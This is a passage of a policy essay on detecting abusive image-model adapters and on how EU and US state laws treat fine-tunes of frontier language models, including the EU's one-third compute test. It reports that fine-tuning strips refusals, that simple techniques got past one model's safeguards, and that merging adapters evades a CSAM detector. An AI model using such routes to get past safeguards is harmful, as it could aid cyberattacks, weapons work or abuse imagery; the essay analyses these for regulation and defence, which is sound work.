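BA = γwaᵀ

where a is the cue that switches the adapter on, w is what it then adds to the picture, and γ is how strongly it does so. An uploader can change the trigger word or the strength, but w has to stay much the same if the adapter is to keep drawing the same subject. A standard matrix calculation recovers w from the file without running the model.

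Africa and colleagues tested the classifier on adapters trained on synthetic faces of children, youths and adults. It scored 0.993 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and made no confident mistakes on 627 adapters of unrelated subjects such as birds and textures. When the adapters produced the face only in response to a hidden trigger, it still scored 0.96 for children. The fingerprint also survived rescaling and rounding of the weights, so hubs might be able to use it to find altered copies that a hash would miss, although they didn't test that.

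All of their adapters were harmless, and detecting a child's face isn't the same as detecting abuse. A parent's adapter for birthday cards and an offender's adapter made from school portraits could look almost identical to this classifier. For the same reason, it can't tell whether the woman in the example agreed to an adapter of her face.

Suriyakumar and colleagues, from MIT, Boston University and Thorn, did test real CSAM adapters, which stayed with organizations authorized to hold them. Their method feeds random noise into a model with the adapter loaded and records the numbers inside the model as it removes the noise. It uses no prompt and never turns the result into a picture. (A cautious lawyer might still ask whether the unfinished result is data "capable of conversion" into one.)

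The method recognized every CSAM adapter in the test: 18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for SDXL and 74 for Flux. These samples are small, and a method that misses about 15 percent of such adapters could still find all 18. The tested method also wrongly flagged between under 1 percent and about 4 percent of ordinary adapters, depending on the base model. It flagged 2 to 4 percent of adapters for adult sexual content, but some of those may have been trained on CSAM.

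Even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms on a large hub. Suppose users upload 100,000 adapters, 50 of which are built to generate CSAM, and a classifier finds all 50 but wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. It would flag about 2,050 files, and only one in 41 would be a CSAM adapter. A hub could reasonably hold the flagged files for review, but it shouldn't delete them or report their uploaders based on the flag alone.

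The method also looks only for adapters trained directly on abusive material. Suriyakumar and colleagues say it doesn't cover harmful abilities that come from combining or merging models. Someone who pairs an innocent likeness adapter with a pornographic one could therefore avoid detection.

### Moderating hosted inference

A host that runs the model keeps control of the software around it. The host can refuse a request, check each picture before the user sees it, and suspend users who keep trying to generate harmful ones. Repeated attempts are much riskier for the user when the host can see them, so a model that takes a dozen prompts to produce a harmful image is less dangerous on a website than on a home computer.

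Concept erasure is also more useful here because visitors can't retrain the model themselves. According to Suriyakumar and colleagues, Civitai uses a form of it to prevent its web generator from producing CSAM. But an adapter is itself a fine-tune, so if a host lets visitors load any adapter, one may bring back what the erasure suppressed. The host should test the base model with adapters loaded as well as on its own.

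These measures help only if the host uses them, and AI Forensics found almost no checks in the code of the Spaces it reviewed. Keeping the weights private isn't enough either. Kamachee and colleagues cite an analysis that found that xAI's Grok produced 7,751 sexualized images in one hour in January 2026.

Hosted moderation gives lawful users less privacy and wrongly blocks some of their requests. A host that inspects every request may learn about people's health or sexuality, and a strict nudity filter will block some medical illustrations and life drawings. A rule against undressing people in uploaded photographs avoids many of these mistaken blocks, because few artists or doctors need to do that.

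## What does this imply for fine-tunes of frontier models?

People fine-tune language models as well as image models, often to stop them from refusing requests. Developers usually train chatbots to refuse requests such as one for help breaking into a bank's computers. If a model's weights are public, someone can retrain it to comply and upload the result to the same hubs that host image adapters. This matters most for frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, because a version that doesn't refuse might give real help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

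The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated that on 3 December the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The gap for the leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days. These figures exclude any models that closed developers haven't released.

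Raschka's scores measure general ability, and the gap in cybersecurity seems to be wider. Lee and Barry (2026) studied GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, for the research group Epoch AI and found a gap of six to seven months (*Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*). *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven months for two other open-weight models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If a closed model can do something dangerous today, an open-weight model will probably be able to do it before a lawsuit about the closed model reaches trial.

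Some frontier models can be misused with little or no retraining. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. GLM-5.3 has safeguards, but *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques usually got past them. That work was published through Anthropic, which sells access to closed models and so has a commercial interest in the comparison. When a published model can do harm without fine-tuning, as with the image editors that undress anyone, there is no fine-tuner to hold responsible.

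The laws on abusive image models rely on four techniques that lawmakers could apply to language models:

- A purpose test punishes people who make or supply a model for abuse.
- A safeguard duty requires the first developer to prevent foreseeable misuse.
- Notice and removal requires a host to act once somebody reports an illegal file.
- A shift of responsibility makes someone who changes a model enough answer for it as its developer.

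### Proving what a language model is for

A purpose test works well against a language model that somebody trains on fraudulent emails and sells to criminals. English law has such a test for hacking tools. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to make, adapt or supply an article, which can be a program or data, intending that someone use it for hacking. An EU directive from 2013 requires member states to criminalize supplying programs "designed or adapted primarily" for attacks on computer systems. A court would have to decide whether weights are a program, but the British Act's wording seems broad enough to cover them.

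A criminal purpose is much harder to infer from a general language model's lack of refusals than from an adapter trained on one child's photographs, because a model that answers every question could have been made for almost any purpose. A security team may want one that will attack the team's own network, and a novelist may want one that will discuss poison. Researchers also remove refusals to measure what a model can do.

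Lawmakers could drop the requirement of intent. Section 3A already partly does this, since it also covers a person who supplies an article believing that someone is likely to use it for hacking. Security professionals objected to this part of the offense because they routinely share tools that criminals also use. A belief test might cover nearly everyone who uploads a model without refusals, since any uploader can guess that a few of the thousands of people who download it will misuse it.

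### The same answer can be a crime or a repair

A sexual image of a real child is illegal almost regardless of who has it, whereas help with hacking can be lawful or criminal depending on who asks for it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 study in which researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. They did this to warn people about the problem, but the same output could be criminal in the hands of someone planning to use it. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can also help people defend their systems, so a model that refused every such request would be less useful to people who fix software.

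A safeguard duty is easier to defend for subjects where very few people have a lawful need for the information, so the case is stronger for detailed instructions for spreading a pathogen than for information about software flaws. Even with pathogens, a developer has to separate the dangerous material from ordinary vaccine research, which is harder than recognizing a request to undress someone in a photograph.

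The duty also needs a safeguard that survives fine-tuning. Filtering the training data gave image models almost no protection against retraining. It may work better for language models, since dangerous expertise consists partly of specific facts that are hard to work out from general knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text relevant to biological weapons from the training data of language models with about 7 billion parameters. The models resisted extensive retraining on such text, with no apparent loss of unrelated abilities. But they could still use the missing information if someone put it in the prompt, and they were far smaller than frontier models.

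Filtering is a poor way to prevent hacking, because attacking software takes largely the same knowledge as writing and repairing it. A developer required to ensure that its weights never help a hacker could probably comply only by not publishing them.

### Nobody to send the notice

The woman in the earlier example can recognize an adapter of her face and report it to the host, but people harmed in a cyberattack usually don't know which model the attacker used, or whether the attacker used one. They also learn of the harm too late to prevent it.

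A safety institute, or the developer of the original model, could send the notice instead. But a notice has to explain why the content is illegal, and a language model without refusals is legal in most places. The host could still remove the model under its own rules, though it would then be making policy for everyone who uses the hub.

Removing one fine-tune of a language model also achieves less than removing an image adapter that depicts a private person. If a hub deletes the only adapter of her, a stranger who wants to make pictures of her has to train a new one from her photographs. But versions of the same language model that have had their refusals removed are largely interchangeable, so someone who can't find one will download another. Removal works best when a file has an unusual ability, for example because its maker trained it on data that few others have.

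A host that runs the model for visitors can also review each account's questions together and close accounts that appear to be misusing the model. This gives the host some of the context that a filter on single answers lacks. For example, hundreds of questions about one hospital's network reveal far more about a user's intent than one question about a software flaw. Companies that sell access to closed models use the same approach.

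### The EU's one-third rule

The remaining technique is to shift responsibility to whoever changes the model. The EU's AI Act puts separate duties on providers of "general-purpose" models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. These providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model also presents a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the provider must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

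The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) says the Act doesn't settle who has these duties after someone fine-tunes a model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) try to fill the gap by treating a modifier as a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

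A rough example shows how far an ordinary adapter falls below that line. A common rule of thumb for the computing power needed to train a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model reads in training. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. Someone then trains a LoRA adapter for it on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each, going through them three times, which makes 15 million tokens:

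- The original training takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.
- A third of that is 4 × 10²⁴ operations.
- The adapter takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10⁷ = 9 × 10¹⁸ operations.

The adapter would need about 440,000 times as much computing power to reach the threshold. The estimate overstates the computing power it uses, because training an adapter doesn't update the base model's weights. Model size (N) appears in both calculations and cancels out, so the comparison in effect depends on the amount of training data. This modifier would need almost 7 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

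If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing power was used to train the original model, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. Training the adapter took about 1/3,700 of the lower threshold.

The calculation does not depend on what the 10,000 examples teach. The result would be the same for an adapter that makes a model write in the style of legal letters and one that makes it stop refusing requests. A fine-tune can make a model much more dangerous while adding negligible computing power, so a test based on computing power will not detect the change.

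The European Commission's guidelines call the one-third figure only "indicative", so the Commission could argue that removing refusals from a model with systemic risk significantly changes that risk, however little compute it takes. A fine-tuner could respond by citing the Commission's *General FAQ*, which says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original model's training compute. Neither the guidelines nor the FAQ is binding. A hobbyist could also argue that a free upload isn't a commercial activity.

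Shifting the duties to whoever fine-tunes the model might not achieve much anyway. A hobbyist who became the provider of a model with systemic risk would have to notify the Commission and evaluate the model for dangerous abilities. A careful company could do that, but someone who removed a model's refusals in order to help criminals would ignore the duties, and someone who removed the refusals for fun would probably never learn that the duties exist.

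The guidelines transfer systemic-risk duties for modifications above the threshold partly because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risk. By the same reasoning, the original provider should foresee the effects of small and common modifications, and removing refusals is among the most common. The guidelines also don't let a provider avoid the systemic-risk category by citing its safeguards, so its duty to assess the risk doesn't depend on whether the published model refuses harmful requests.

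The hub plays a smaller role in this scheme. When a developer uploads a general-purpose model to someone else's repository, the guidelines treat the developer, not the hub, as the provider.

The 2026 amendments don't seem to have changed any of this. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports no change to the rule on modifiers in its summary of July's Digital Omnibus, and the Commission doesn't appear to have revised the one-third figure by early December. According to the guidelines, few modifications may currently meet the criterion, and the Commission may change its approach as the technology develops. The AI Act's ban on nudification tools uses a different test, whether someone made a "significant technical modification", and the EU's product liability rules have their own. The same adapter could therefore count as a major change under one EU law and a trivial one under another.

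### Frontier laws in American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Both laws count later fine-tuning as well as the original training toward that threshold, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) and the law firm Davis Polk. On a quick reading, anyone who adds an adapter to a frontier model becomes the developer of a new frontier model.

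That reading is almost certainly wrong. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes SB 53's definition of a developer as someone who "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. The definition also requires that this person used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. Someone who adds 10¹⁹ operations to another company's 10²⁶ has not used that much. Counting fine-tuning toward the threshold mainly stops a company from splitting one large training run into stages and calling each of them small.

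New York's original bill also covered models made by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that an amendment removed this provision and a cost-based test, leaving a definition nearly identical to California's. Distillation can pass on much of a stronger model's ability with a fraction of the computing power, so removing the provision created another way for a dangerous model to stay below the threshold.

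Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An audit could reveal whether the developer tests how fine-tuning affects its safeguards, but would not examine a fine-tuned version that someone else uploads.

These laws also address different harms than the laws on image models do. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the catastrophic risks the state's law covers, including a foreseeable and material risk that a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring 50 or more people, or cause at least $1 billion in damage. An adapter for making non-consensual intimate imagery falls far below those thresholds, however much it harms one person.

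California's legislature tried to cover derivatives in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have required developers to take steps to prevent critical harms from their models and derivatives of them. The bill's definition of modification included "removing safeguards against hazardous misuse", according to a committee analysis from the California Assembly. Under the final version, a person who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have taken on a developer's duties for the result. A fine-tune below either threshold would have remained a derivative of the original developer's model. The compute threshold for fine-tunes was 30 percent of the bill's main threshold of 10²⁶ operations, close to the one-third that the Commission later chose.

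| Rule | Does a small fine-tune have a new developer? | What the original developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | Normally not | Assess and reduce foreseeable risks, if the model has systemic risk |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No | Meet transparency and reporting duties for its own model |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | No | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm from derivatives too |

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the most expensive models when smaller, more specialized ones might be just as dangerous. The same objection applies to SB 53, which he signed a year later and whose coverage still depends on computing power. But SB 53 requires much less of the developers it covers. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that it doesn't make them liable for what happens downstream.

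### Would duties on hosts and developers concentrate AI in a few firms?

One reason to put duties on first developers and hosts is that there are few of them. A regulator can find the handful of companies that publish frontier weights and the hubs that distribute them, whereas fine-tuners are numerous and often anonymous. Precautions also have to come before publication, because AISI considers the risk of misuse from an open release irreversible. Under the AI Act, the Commission can order a developer to withdraw a general-purpose model from the market, but the order wouldn't delete copies that people had already downloaded.

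Leaving open-weight developers out also weakens the rules on everyone else. Anthropic first limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to trusted defenders because the model could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. Fasano and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 had comparable strengths about five months later, and anyone could download it. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concludes that open-weight models had already made such limits largely pointless. This could equally support extending the limits to open models or dropping the limits and fixing vulnerable software faster. Delaying access by months is still valuable if defenders use the time, as Anthropic says its partners did when they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

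Opponents reply that a strict duty would end open releases. If a developer must ensure that no fine-tune of its model is dangerous, and no safeguard reliably survives fine-tuning, the only safe choice is to keep the weights private. A few companies would then decide what everyone else may ask the models, what access costs and which countries get it. Universities could no longer examine or alter the best models, and a hospital that wanted to keep patients' records on its own computers would have to use a weaker model. AlgorithmWatch made a similar argument about image models, but the argument is stronger here because a general language model has many more lawful uses than a model that undresses people.

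Publishing weights also helps smaller companies compete. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models, stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Once Moonshot publishes the weights, other companies can run the model on their own machines, so it reaches more users than Moonshot could serve alone. According to Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, the company was competing directly with Anthropic and OpenAI with far fewer resources.

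Each side has money at stake. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has called a world dominated by open-weight models "a dystopian hellscape", and OpenAI earns most of its money from models whose weights it doesn't release. Moonshot benefits commercially when its weights spread, and Hugging Face's business depends on having models to host. These interests are a reason to check the claims, but they don't make either argument wrong.

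A practical objection is that the strongest open-weight models come from China. By Raschka's figures, a rule that stopped every American company from publishing weights would not affect the best open-weight model, and people who relied on Ergo would switch to Kimi. The EU can regulate foreign developers that supply the European market, and both the EU and the United States can regulate hubs on their territory. But a developer can offer the file on its own website, and people who want it for a crime will download it there.

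How much a legal duty concentrates AI development in a few companies depends mostly on what it requires. A developer that can afford to train a frontier model can afford to fine-tune it before release, measure which dangerous abilities appear and publish the results. It could also give outside testers the weights a few weeks early. These duties would cost little compared with the training run and wouldn't apply to a university or a hobbyist. A duty to remove models that their uploaders advertise for fraud would also be cheap for hubs, but only the largest hubs could afford to test every upload for hacking ability.

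The hard case is a developer that has taken every affordable precaution except withholding the weights, and whose own tests show that light retraining lets the model give serious help with a biological weapon. A duty to act on that result would mean keeping the weights private, which leaves the ability with the few companies that have closed models. That seems justified for weapons that could kill thousands of people. It is much harder to justify for hacking in general, where defenders need the same ability and other developers may publish a comparable model within months.
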